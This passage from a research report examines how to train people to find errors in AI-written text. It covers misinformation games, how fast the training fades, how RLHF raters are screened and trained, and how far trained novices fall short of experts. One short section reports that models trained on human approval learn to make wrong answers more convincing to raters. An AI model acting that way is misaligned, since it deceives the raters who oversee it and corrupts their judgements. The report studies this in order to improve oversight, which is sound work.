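Without feedback, players of Harmony Square lost as much trust in true posts as in misleading ones. The critics' main result therefore also appears in the game developers' own data.

With feedback, players got better at telling true items from misleading ones, mainly because they trusted true items more. They did not become any harsher on misleading items than players without feedback. A reviewer who improved in the same way would raise fewer false alarms but catch about as many errors, which is useful but may not be what an employer expects from a course on catching errors.

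The researchers compared people who happened to play in different months, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Feedback had a moderate benefit in Harmony Square (0.39 standard deviations) and a tiny one in Bad News (0.06), as measured by the area under the ROC curve.

Two laboratory experiments give stronger evidence, because Leder and colleagues assigned people to feedback at random and tested them again a week later. In the first, 191 people played Bad News and then rated 12 new posts, and half received feedback on their ratings. In the later test, everyone rated the posts they had seen before the game. People without feedback had lowered their ratings of misleading posts only slightly (by 0.14 standard deviations) and rated true posts much as before. Feedback lowered ratings of misleading posts by a further 0.56 and raised ratings of true posts by 1.03.

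Some of that large effect may be superficial, because the feedback praised people only for ratings near the ends of the scale and they may have learned to give more extreme answers. In the second experiment, with just over 300 people in the United Kingdom, one group received feedback only on whether each rating was right or wrong. The benefit was smaller but still there a week later (0.35 for misleading posts and 0.47 for true ones).

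Another group, which also had to name the tactic in each post, did worse on misleading posts than the group with simple feedback. Leder and colleagues suggest that looking for tactics, which is the skill the games teach, may have distracted people from judging whether the post was reliable.

No group received feedback without playing the game, so the feedback exercise might work just as well without it. The researchers accept this, but argue that few people would volunteer to rate headlines without a game. An employer who trains staff during working hours does not need to attract volunteers.

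### How quickly the effect fades

In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) compared Bad News with Tetris over longer periods. In the first experiment, people rated headlines immediately after playing and again 1, 5 and 13 weeks later. Bad News still affected their ratings of fake headlines at 13 weeks. In the second experiment, the researchers tested people immediately and then not again until nine weeks later, when the effect had disappeared.

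The likely explanation is that the tests in weeks 1 and 5 refreshed the lesson. But this is an inference from two separate experiments, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to more or fewer tests.

The tests also appear to have reinforced players' suspicion of news rather than their ability to tell true from false. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the first experiment, the area under the curve, which measures that ability, averaged 0.88 for Bad News players both before and after the game. Their bias towards judging news false rose from −0.16 to an average of 0.14 and stayed high for 13 weeks. Even the Tetris players had become slightly more suspicious by the final test.

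Maertens and colleagues (2025) measured the decline more closely in five experiments with 11,759 people. They tested Bad News, the written message about climate science, and a short video about emotional language, at delays of roughly 10 and 30 days. After about 10 days, some participants also received a booster, which was the same text again for the written message and a new version of the game for Bad News.

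The table shows differences from the control group, measured in standard deviations. For the message, this is the difference in how much agreement people thought there was among scientists, and for Bad News it is how much less reliable they found misleading posts.

| | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
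| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |

The message lost about half its effect in eight days, and Bad News lost about two-thirds in nine days. If the loss was steady over that time, the effect of Bad News halved every five or six days. The decline then seems to slow, since the effect of the message shrank by only about another quarter over the next three weeks. The videos could also remain effective for a month.

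It is unclear why the game's effect faded faster than the message's. Players may have had more to forget, since Bad News covers six tactics in 15 minutes, while the message taught a single point about one topic.

The benefits of more training do not necessarily last longer either. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes a brief written lesson that still helped a week later, and a five-day game whose benefit had disappeared by the follow-up test.

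### Remembering the lesson

According to inoculation theory, the effect might fade because people stop feeling threatened and lose the motivation to resist. Maertens and colleagues compared this explanation with forgetting. They tested people's memory of the inoculation's content with multiple-choice questions, and asked how motivated they were to defend themselves against misinformation.

People who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better, and memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. Reading the climate message a second time improved memory three weeks later by 0.74 standard deviations but did not change motivation.

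The evidence linking memory to resistance is partly correlational. Attentive people may remember more and also be harder to mislead, whatever the lesson taught them. The evidence for the booster is also weaker than the table might suggest. After 29 days, people who read the message twice did clearly better than the control group, but not significantly better than people who read it once (p = 0.085). The second game had no significant effect.

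### How often would people need a refresher?

Employers should expect a single short session to lose more than half of its effect within about ten days. In the experiment with the written message, people who read it again after eight days still had nearly two-thirds of the original effect three weeks later. A second session after about a week, then one every month, would therefore be a reasonable starting point, although nobody has tested such a schedule on people who review AI output. The BMJ's reviewers seem to have lost their advantage more slowly, over several months, so a full course may need fewer refreshers than a game.

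A test can refresh the training without repeating the lesson. Leder and colleagues cite work by Capewell and colleagues, who found that the effects of misinformation training fade quickly unless people take a test right afterwards. Answering questions makes people recall and apply the lesson, which strengthens their memory of it.

A refresher for the office assistant who checks market summaries could consist of 12 claims from AI-written summaries, some correct and some wrong, and would take about nine minutes at 46 seconds per claim. The assistant should see the right answer after each claim, since the experiments with Bad News suggest that tests without feedback may only keep people suspicious. Including correct claims is important for the same reason. In the experiments by Leder and colleagues, most of the benefit came from learning which items to trust.

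The effect of testing also makes it harder to find out how long training lasts. A firm that tests the same staff every month will probably find that their skill holds up, but this doesn't show that the skill would have lasted without the tests. The firm could instead randomly divide the staff into three groups and give each group only one delayed test, after one, three or six months.

### Do AI errors resemble misinformation?

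Misinformation games teach people to recognise manipulation tactics, such as frightening readers, blaming a conspiracy or attacking someone. AI errors usually involve none of these. The market summary contains no such tactics, and its wrong total appears in an ordinary sentence. An assistant trained to look for manipulation would find none and might trust the summary more as a result.

The invented trade report comes closest to the game's impersonation tactic, because it relies on the authority of a real association. But players learn to spot accounts that look slightly wrong, and a made-up citation can look exactly like a real one.

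Knowing manipulation tactics is more relevant when someone uses AI to persuade people than when a reader is checking a summary for mistakes. Propaganda written by a chatbot may well use emotional language or set groups against each other, and a player of Bad News could recognise these tactics whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

None of the inoculation studies described here used chatbot errors as the weakened example. The nearest equivalent is probably the text about ChatGPT that Puppart and Aru gave to Estonian pupils. Like an inoculation, it contained a warning and some examples, and it mainly led pupils to reject more correct answers. The game Bad News, without feedback, had much the same effect.

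An inoculation against AI errors would have to teach a check for each type of mistake instead of a warning sign. For example, it could show a summary with an invented source and then show how a search reveals that the source doesn't exist. People would probably forget these checks too, and the results on memory suggest that the benefit would fade as they forgot. But a check is easier to write down than a feeling for manipulation, so the assistant could keep a list next to the screen instead of memorizing the checks.

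## How are the people who rate language-model outputs chosen and trained?

Forgetting should be less of a problem for people who check AI output every day. Raters, also called annotators or labellers, are paid to judge language-model outputs, so their employers could train them for weeks and keep testing them. But published accounts describe more screening than training, and the screening often does not test whether a rater can find a factual error.

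### What depends on raters

A rater typically reads a prompt and several answers to it, then scores or ranks the answers. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

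One overlooked error can put several wrong comparisons into the training data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and researchers trained the reward model on every possible pair (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Nine answers make 36 pairs, so a labeller who ranks a faulty answer first when it belongs last gets eight pairs wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing to raters.

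Raters also decide which models do well in evaluations. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns against evaluating a model with the same raters who trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit their quirks.

More recently, researchers have begun using raters to check AI judges, which are language models that score other models' output. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts, and half of these papers also used AI judges. If raters overlook a certain kind of error, an AI judge that also overlooks it will appear accurate.

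### From screening test to removal

Projects that take quality seriously tend to combine several of these steps:

1. Candidates take a screening test. For *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had to pass an English test that resembled the real task. They also needed experience of at least 500 tasks and a 90% approval rate.
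2. Those who pass receive written guidelines, which define what to look for and explain how to handle unusual cases.
3. They practise, and the researchers correct their mistakes. In *POQue* (2022), a project on events in stories, researchers checked each worker's first 10 to 30 annotations and gave feedback.
4. Several raters judge the same items. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes projects that keep only raters who agree with each other and with experts.
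5. The researchers hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones. In the study with the English test, these made up 5–10% of the work.
6. Raters who do badly get more instruction or lose the job. The *POQue* researchers discarded the work of 26 people. Ten of them had obviously made no effort, but the other 16 had tried and still did not follow the instructions after repeated feedback.

Few published projects report much selection or training of raters. Only 22% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed mention any procedure to ensure good ratings, such as a training period or a pilot study, and only 6% mention filtering out bad data. Some researchers probably did more than they reported.

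Mei and colleagues trained their own team for three weeks. Everyone attended a meeting about the guidelines, labelled 10 papers alone, discussed each disagreement with one of the lead researchers, and then labelled five more. After that, they agreed with the leads 73% of the time. They mostly recorded whether a paper reported certain details. That seems easier than finding errors in a market summary, so a rater who has only read the guidelines may well be unprepared.

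Hidden test items resemble the fictional weapons in airport X-rays. Airport screeners get immediate feedback, but in the study that used the English test, researchers simply rejected the work of people who failed a hidden question. Hidden items used this way can remove weak raters but can't teach them what they missed.

Test questions may not remove the right people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), each annotator judged 20 quotations with two test questions mixed in. Someone who could answer only half of such questions would pass both a quarter of the time. And if the right answer is defined as the one most raters gave, a careful rater who spots an error the others missed will fail the test.

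### What InstructGPT's screening tested

OpenAI found its labellers through the freelance site Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. It wanted people who would notice offensive or upsetting content, and it judged candidates on four things:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- how often their rankings of several answers matched the researchers' rankings
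- how well they wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The final choice was subjective, but the researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two and an average score of at least 6 out of 7 on the third. A much higher agreement threshold might have excluded the researchers themselves, since in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers who compared pairs of summaries agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

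Only the rankings could have shown whether a candidate noticed factual errors, and only if the researchers had noticed them too.

The guidelines also affected how labellers treated errors. When labellers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If a labeller ranked a useful but partly wrong answer highly in the training data, the ranking alone can't show whether they missed the error or saw it and followed instructions.

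### The use of specialists

Public accounts by AI laboratories or data suppliers of how they trained their raters in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Raters can't easily describe their training either, because many work under restrictive non-disclosure agreements, according to a report by the American union CWA. Academic papers give more detail, and many now use specialists. Of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed that gave any background on their raters, 50% used people they described as domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors.

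Specialist raters cost more than non-specialists. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation evaluation, expert annotators earned about twice as much per hour as the other assessors. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three ordinary crowd workers earned about $18 an hour, after a pilot study in which the researchers assessed the quality and consistency of their work.

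"Expert" can mean several things. *RAVEL* (2026) used 36 writing experts to score AI-written texts, but 23 of them were still studying for a master's degree or a doctorate. The three experts in the study with the English test were postgraduate students of language technology, paid $30 an hour. Their background suits checking a summarisation system but would not help much with checking a medical answer.

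These examples show that specialist raters are common in research, but not how far AI companies have replaced general raters with specialists or whether the specialists get any training in finding errors.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often report agreement between raters as evidence that the ratings are good. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but raters who flag very little will agree on most items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

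κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters check the same 100 claims from AI-written market summaries. Each flags 10, and five of the claims are flagged by both.

| | Second rater flags | Second rater accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 5 | 5 |
| First rater accepts | 5 | 85 |

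Suppose two raters each flag 10 of the same 100 claims, and their decisions match on 90. If each had picked 10 claims at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because both would have accepted about 81 and flagged about one. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%. In a real example, the team trained by Mei and colleagues matched the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51.

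**Raters with a perfect kappa can still be wrong.** Suppose 10 of the 100 claims give wrong totals and another 10 cite invented reports. Both raters add up the figures, but neither searches for the reports, so both flag only the 10 wrong totals. They agree on every claim, so kappa is 1, although each has missed half of the errors. If an expert who catches all 20 errors replaces one of them, kappa falls to 0.62, and a manager who looked only at agreement would think the expert had made the team worse.

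In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues screened Mechanical Turk workers in two stages to find people who could evaluate summaries. The selected workers agreed strongly with each other, but their ratings matched expert judgements less well than expected. The researchers concluded that the workers needed further training in judging correctness.

Choosing raters by how well they agree with their colleagues is reasonable for judging the quality of writing, where there may be no single right answer, but it is a poor way to find the person who notices an error nobody else sees. In *RAVEL*, the five experts who agreed most with the others rechecked all the ratings the researchers planned to publish. Dropping workers with lower agreement doesn't necessarily improve the data either; *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that it did not help.

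Majority votes have a similar limit. In the same study, the majority view of three labellers matched the researchers' view 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labellers. But those labellers were comparing two summaries, and a majority vote works differently on errors that most people miss. Suppose three raters each catch 40% of errors and wrongly flag 20% of correct claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority will flag only 35% of the errors and 10% of the correct claims. The majority is better than one rater at telling errors from correct claims (d′ rises from 0.59 to 0.88), but it misses more errors. If a missed error does serious harm, it may be better to recheck every claim that any of the three flags. That would catch 78% of the errors, but about half of the correct claims would be rechecked too.

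### Confident errors

Raters are especially likely to miss errors in confident answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers authoritative and others cautious. Crowd workers checked each answer for seven kinds of error, including factual ones. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate how many were actually wrong.

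| Instruction to the model | Answers that crowd workers called factually wrong | Answers that the researchers called factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers got the order backwards, finding the most errors in cautious answers, which had the fewest according to the researchers. Even if all their flags were right, the workers caught at most about 57% of the factual errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones.

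These percentages are rough. The researchers' figures are based on only about six, 12 and 14 faulty answers, and the researchers could see the tone of the answers they were checking. A cautious tone also tended to make answers shorter, with fewer claims. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Carelessness may not be the explanation. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues included hidden checks in which one of the two answers came from a different question. Workers gave that answer the lower score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although an irrelevant answer can be true. They seem to have formed an overall impression of an answer and then judged the individual errors to match it.

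Their pay may have encouraged this. The guidelines told workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour. That implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

There appears to be no direct replication with newer models. The closest evidence is probably Park and colleagues' finding that people detect fewer errors in confidently worded explanations. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern to languages other than English.

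In the study by Hosking and colleagues, answers that sounded more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores (r = 0.68), though better answers may simply sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals to answer did. The researchers suggest that a selected group of trained raters with suitable incentives might do better, but they did not test this.

### Selection, training or pay?

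The broadest comparison of these measures is *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015), which compared 34 strategies using 68,000 judgements from Mechanical Turk workers. The workers estimated the number of people in photographs, rated the emotional tone of tweets, picked out a word that did not belong in a list, and judged how credible tweets were.

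Screening workers for relevant abilities and training them to apply the categories worked best. These measures improved accuracy more than a well-known method that relies on how workers report their answers. The researchers tested every strategy with and without a bonus for good work. They measured accuracy against both expert judgements and the most common answer, so the improvement was not just workers agreeing with each other more.

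Clear guidelines can also improve accuracy more than bonus pay. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) randomly assigned 307 people to label images under specific rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. A rule is like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a standard is like a ban on driving too fast. People with rules were 14% more accurate than people with the standard. A £3 bonus for accuracy, on top of basic pay of £4.50, improved accuracy by 3%.

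People with both rules and the bonus did best, at about 87%, but they took 32% longer per image than people with neither. Money may matter more when the work is hard. *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) had 1,135 workers label emotions and found that how a bonus was presented affected performance on the difficult items.

None of these experiments asked people to find errors in AI output. Raters can decide whether an image belongs in a category by applying a rule, but a rule for checking a drug dose can only require them to look it up. On this evidence, an employer should probably spend first on screening, specific guidelines and training, and then on bonuses. The screening test should contain real errors that experts have confirmed, including some in confident answers, because a test of attention or agreement would not have revealed the weakness that Hosking and colleagues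 found.

### What raters say about the job

SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* reports that raters who spoke to The Guardian complained of unclear instructions, too little training and very short deadlines, and that some had to assess medical answers they were not qualified to judge. The SlashGear writer had also worked as a rater and found the deadlines too short for careful work.

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarises a Guardian article which claimed that raters of Google's AI products without special expertise had to verify answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine. The Nation (2025) reported that workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters work on Google's Gemini, were demanding better pay and job security. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation.

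Similar complaints go back several years. OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked, underpaid* quotes a Bloomberg report saying that raters without specific expertise assessed answers on medication doses and state laws, sometimes within three minutes. Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) cites a former employee of the data supplier Appen who said raters could be given two minutes for work that needed 15.

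People with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters, so these accounts can't show how common such conditions are. By contrast, most of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who replied to OpenAI's own survey enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair. But the survey was voluntary, and OpenAI had given these labellers regular feedback, which not every contractor does.

The deadlines alone would limit what training can achieve. Irons and colleagues found that people took 46 seconds per claim when they already had the source, so three minutes is enough for about four claims. A rater who first has to find a reliable source on medication doses will check fewer. Some raters may turn to AI for help, as Fortune reports many Mechanical Turk workers had already done by 2023, but a second chatbot is not an independent check if it makes the same mistakes.

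## How much of the gap to experts remains after training?

An employer choosing between hiring specialists and training generalists needs to know how close training would bring the generalists to the specialists' level. The best evidence comes from studies that give trained novices and experts the same test, and the clearest of these use X-ray images. In one X-ray study, the best novices caught up with specialists in about an hour. The gap is much larger on other tasks, especially when the reviewer has to know the right answer to spot an error.

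### Hip fractures

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trained about 140 people, mostly undergraduates, who had never learned to read X-rays. The trainees saw hips one at a time, half of them fractured, and decided whether each had a fracture. After a mistake, the program showed the image again with arrows pointing to the fracture, if there was one, but nobody explained what fractures look like.

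Across six experiments, the novices practiced on 200 to 1,280 images, then took a test without feedback on new images. Five board-certified radiologists and five first- or second-year radiology residents took a test drawn from the same pool.

Before training, novices were right 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing. After 1,280 images over two days, the top five novices were more accurate than the radiologists. Chen and colleagues estimate, by interpolating between experiments, that the top five would have matched the residents after 1,037 images and the radiologists after 1,121, or about 52 minutes of practice. A later paper on lung cancer reports that both the top novices and the radiologists were right about 90% of the time.

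Chen and colleagues picked the top five by their scores on the first half of the test and measured their accuracy on the second half, so lucky scores in the first half could not inflate the result. They argue that selecting the top scorers makes the comparison with radiologists fairer, because radiologists also had to compete for their jobs. But the top five were about a fifth of the group, so an employer would have to select people as well as train them.

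**The average novice did not reach even the residents' level after 1,280 images.** The average may overstate how well novices learned, because it excludes nine people in the first five experiments who never did better than chance. Chen and colleagues assume these people were not trying, but some may have tried and failed to learn. But novices spent less time on each image during training than the experts did during their test (2.8 seconds against 4.6), so part of the remaining gap may come from haste.

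The task also left out much of what radiologists know. The researchers had removed X-rays with metal implants or bone tumours, and participants only had to say whether a fracture was present, not how serious it was. Chen and colleagues expect only part of the skill to transfer to other bones. They tested people right after training, so it is unclear how long the skill lasts.

Two of the results could help people design practice material for reviewers. People who practised only on difficult images did worse than people who practised on a random selection, even though they completed more trials. A firm that planted only its trickiest errors in practice material might therefore get poor results. People who saw 320 images twice did not do detectably worse than people who saw 640 different ones, so a trainer may not need a huge stock of examples.

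### Lung tumours

The same kind of practice helped much less when the abnormality was hard to see. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) gave 60 novices 180 training trials a day for four days. In each trial, participants saw a cancerous and a healthy chest X-ray side by side, chose the cancerous one and clicked on the tumour. The program showed them the right answer after each step.

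Before training, the trainees' d′ was about 0, so they could not tell cancerous images from healthy ones. After training, their d′ on new images was between 0.66 and 1.01, depending on the experiment. A d′ of 1.01 corresponds to only about 69% correct when half the images show cancer and the person does not favor either answer.

The gains also depended on how visible the tumour was. Participants flagged 66% of the new images with the most obvious tumours, but only 41% of those with the most subtle ones. They also flagged 41% of the healthy images, so they had not learned to tell images with the subtlest tumours from healthy ones.

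No radiologists took this test, so the remaining share of the gap is unknown. Sha and colleagues cite research on other radiological tasks in which people needed several years of training to reach expert level. These figures are averages for all participants, and the average novice did not match the experts on hip fractures either, so the contrast between the two tasks is smaller than it looks.

Some of what participants learned applied only to the images they had trained on. When the researchers cut the tumours out of those images, participants could still tell which had come from cancer patients, presumably because they remembered incidental details such as a slightly darker rib cage. They could not do this with new images. Testing people on their own practice material would therefore have overstated their skill.

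### Students and professional screeners

Experts might do better because they are naturally better at spotting things, in which case training would not help much. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* (2019), Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues tested this with 128 students and 112 professional airport screeners. Both groups looked for a letter T among similar shapes and for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags.

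| | Students | Professional screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Letter search (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| X-ray bags (d_a, s = 0.5) | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The professionals were no better than the students at finding letters but much better at finding weapons. Hättenschwiler and colleagues had tried to limit the advantage of professional knowledge by using black-and-white images and weapons with familiar shapes, and by showing everyone each weapon for 10 seconds before the test. The professionals still had a large lead after the researchers allowed for differences in visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed. The students scored higher on processing speed.

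According to *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, radiologists locate abnormalities in medical images better than novices do, but are no better at finding Waldo in a picture book. Experts seem to have learned what the material in their field looks like, which is encouraging for training because other people could learn it too.

But selection may explain part of the screeners' lead. Many European airports test applicants on recognising objects in X-ray images, and Hättenschwiler and colleagues based their baggage task on such a test. The students had no training, so the experiment measured the gap that training would have to close and doesn't show how much of it would remain afterwards.

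Comparing experts with students may also make the gap look larger than it is. *Solving the Border Control Problem*, a paper on matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, describes a study by White and colleagues in which forensic experts beat students on three tests. On two of the three, the experts did no better than colleagues from the same organisation whose jobs did not involve matching faces. The paper suggests that students who take part for course credit may not try as hard. A firm comparing its trained staff with experts should therefore make sure that both groups have a reason to do well.

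### Comparisons on AI output

No published experiment appears to have trained non-experts to find errors in AI-generated text, code or analysis and then compared them with experts on the same items. The closest studies use different tasks.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* compared ordinary people with super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Without training, super-recognisers identified 41% of AI-generated faces and ordinary people about 30%. Other participants first had about five minutes of training, in which they saw examples of flaws such as a misplaced tooth and practised with feedback. The training helped both groups by a similar amount, so the gap did not close. This may not apply to experts in a field, because super-recognisers have a talent rather than specialist knowledge.

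*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) judges training by the gap that remains between novices and experts. Novices in five groups wrote replies to students' mistakes. One group had no added guidance, another had a framework based on interviews with expert tutors, and the other three had guidance written by a language model. None of the novices searched AI output for errors, but a similar design would suit that task well.

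### Why some gaps close and others don't

Short practice works well for hip fractures because the fractures are visible, similar ones recur, and learners find out within seconds whether they were right. The lung study also gave immediate feedback on a recurring kind of abnormality, but people learned little about tumours they could hardly see.

Some AI errors meet all three conditions. The office assistant who checks market summaries could practise on dozens of tables with wrong totals and see the correct sum after each one. An expert would have little advantage at this task because it requires only addition.

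Practice should help much less with errors that only someone who knows the right answer can see. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) describes what specialists noticed when they evaluated AI answers about research papers. In one case, a model comparing older and newer studies gave generic contrasts and missed the central advance in method. Specialists also found answers that confused technical concepts or got basic scientific principles wrong. A non-expert would probably find such answers reasonable. Feedback would show them the advance that the comparison missed, but they would have to recognize a different one in the next paper.

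The same specialists found answers that contradicted themselves, for instance by giving two incompatible values. Non-experts could learn to look for such contradictions, so training could close the gap for some errors and barely affect it for others, even within one set of AI answers.

X-rays are also harder to read when people have to classify a fracture. In *Algorithm Improves Acetabular Fracture Radiograph Interpretation Among Inexperienced Practitioners* (Butler, Selley and colleagues, 2022), medical students correctly classified 4 of 20 hip socket fractures. Three weeks later, using a step-by-step procedure for choosing the category, they got an average of 8.3 right. Half of them had also been given a lesson, which made no detectable difference. The written procedure supplied some of the knowledge the students lacked, as a specific checklist item can, but they still misclassified more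 than half of the fractures.

Doctors also struggle with this kind of task, and years of experience evidently don't make it easy. In *CT-generated radiographs in patients with pelvic ring injury*, junior residents classified 31% of injuries correctly from ordinary X-rays, senior residents 51% and trauma specialists 58%, though each figure comes from only 45 judgments.

This explanation rests on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways, including how long people trained and how researchers measured success. A direct test would give the same people equal practice on visible errors and on errors that only someone with knowledge of the field could catch, then compare them with experts on both.

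### Experts as a benchmark

Matching experts is a useful goal only if experts catch most errors. The BMJ's reviewers found about three of the nine errors planted in a paper, and experts who check AI output can also do poorly.

The 12 experts in *EduPanel*, who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. That gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, which means they were reluctant to object. Their instructions told them to verify the ratings and not copy them, so they knew the AI system could be wrong. The researchers had also excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so the experts could have caught the errors they missed by watching carefully.

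However, rating a teaching video is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other before they saw the AI ratings. They also seldom changed their own ratings.

The study used the term "expert" fairly loosely. Experts needed a degree and teaching experience, but the videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first rated the video. One commented that they didn't know enough to judge it, so at least some of the experts were effectively non-experts on that video.

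Experts may also leave an error alone when they have all the information they need to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade an exercise with five answers. The teachers received a list showing which answers were right and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers graded an exercise with four right answers and a fair grade of 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. Others graded an exercise with only one right answer and a fair grade of 2, so it was too generous.

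When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points away if it was labeled as an AI system's. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, compared with about 14% before adjustment. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

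The trial tested deference rather than knowledge, since teachers only had to count the correct answers. The label saying who had suggested the grade was a fairly small part of the problem, because teachers still ended up well away from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had suggested it. Some may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points, but many probably just stayed close to the suggested grade.

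It is unclear why the label has this effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict algorithm seems competent, but they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both situations. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, although the differences from other teachers are uncertain. It would be risky to assume that such people need less training in checking AI output. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the researchers are developing a course for teachers, and Megalokonomou thinks it has to show people when their judgment is likely to fail, because telling them that AI can be wrong is not enough.

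Experts can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI system's predictions, partly because they gave those predictions too little weight. Teaching experts only to be more sceptical could make this worse.

Human review can still remove a large share of errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. An expert benchmark from one task is therefore of little use for judging another.

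### Measuring the share of the gap that training removes

A firm can express progress as the share of the difference in d′ between novices and experts that training removes:

share removed = (d′ after training − d′ before training) / (d′ of experts − d′ before training)

A result of 0% means that training brought novices no closer to experts, and 100% means that they caught up. In the baggage test, students scored 1.6 and professionals 2.6, a gap of 1.0. If a course raised the students' score to 2.0, it would close 40% of the gap and leave 60%. These scores are d_a rather than d′, but the calculation is the same as long as every score uses the same measure.

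The next table compares the two trainees from the earlier worked example with an invented group of experts who took the same test.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trainees, before | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | |
| Trainee A, after | 70% | 38% | 0.83 | About 0% |
| Trainee B, after | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 36% |
| Experts | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | |

For Trainee B, the calculation is (1.37 − 0.84) / (2.32 − 0.84) = 0.53 / 1.48, or about 36%. Using catch rates alone, both trainees closed 57% of the gap, because they went from catching 50% of errors to 70%, and the experts caught 85%. That figure is too high even for Trainee B, who still raises twice as many false alarms as the experts.

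If an untrained control group improved by 0.10 between the two tests, the firm should subtract 0.10 from Trainee B's gain, which would lower the share of the gap closed from 36% to 29%.

The result also depends heavily on the experts. If their d′ were only 1.13, like that of the raters in *EduPanel*, Trainee B would have removed about 180% of the gap while still missing 30% of the errors. A firm should therefore report catch rates and false-alarm rates alongside the share of the gap removed. The share is also unreliable when the gap is this small, because an error of 0.1 in Trainee B's final d′ would change it by about 34 percentage points, compared with 7 in the original example.

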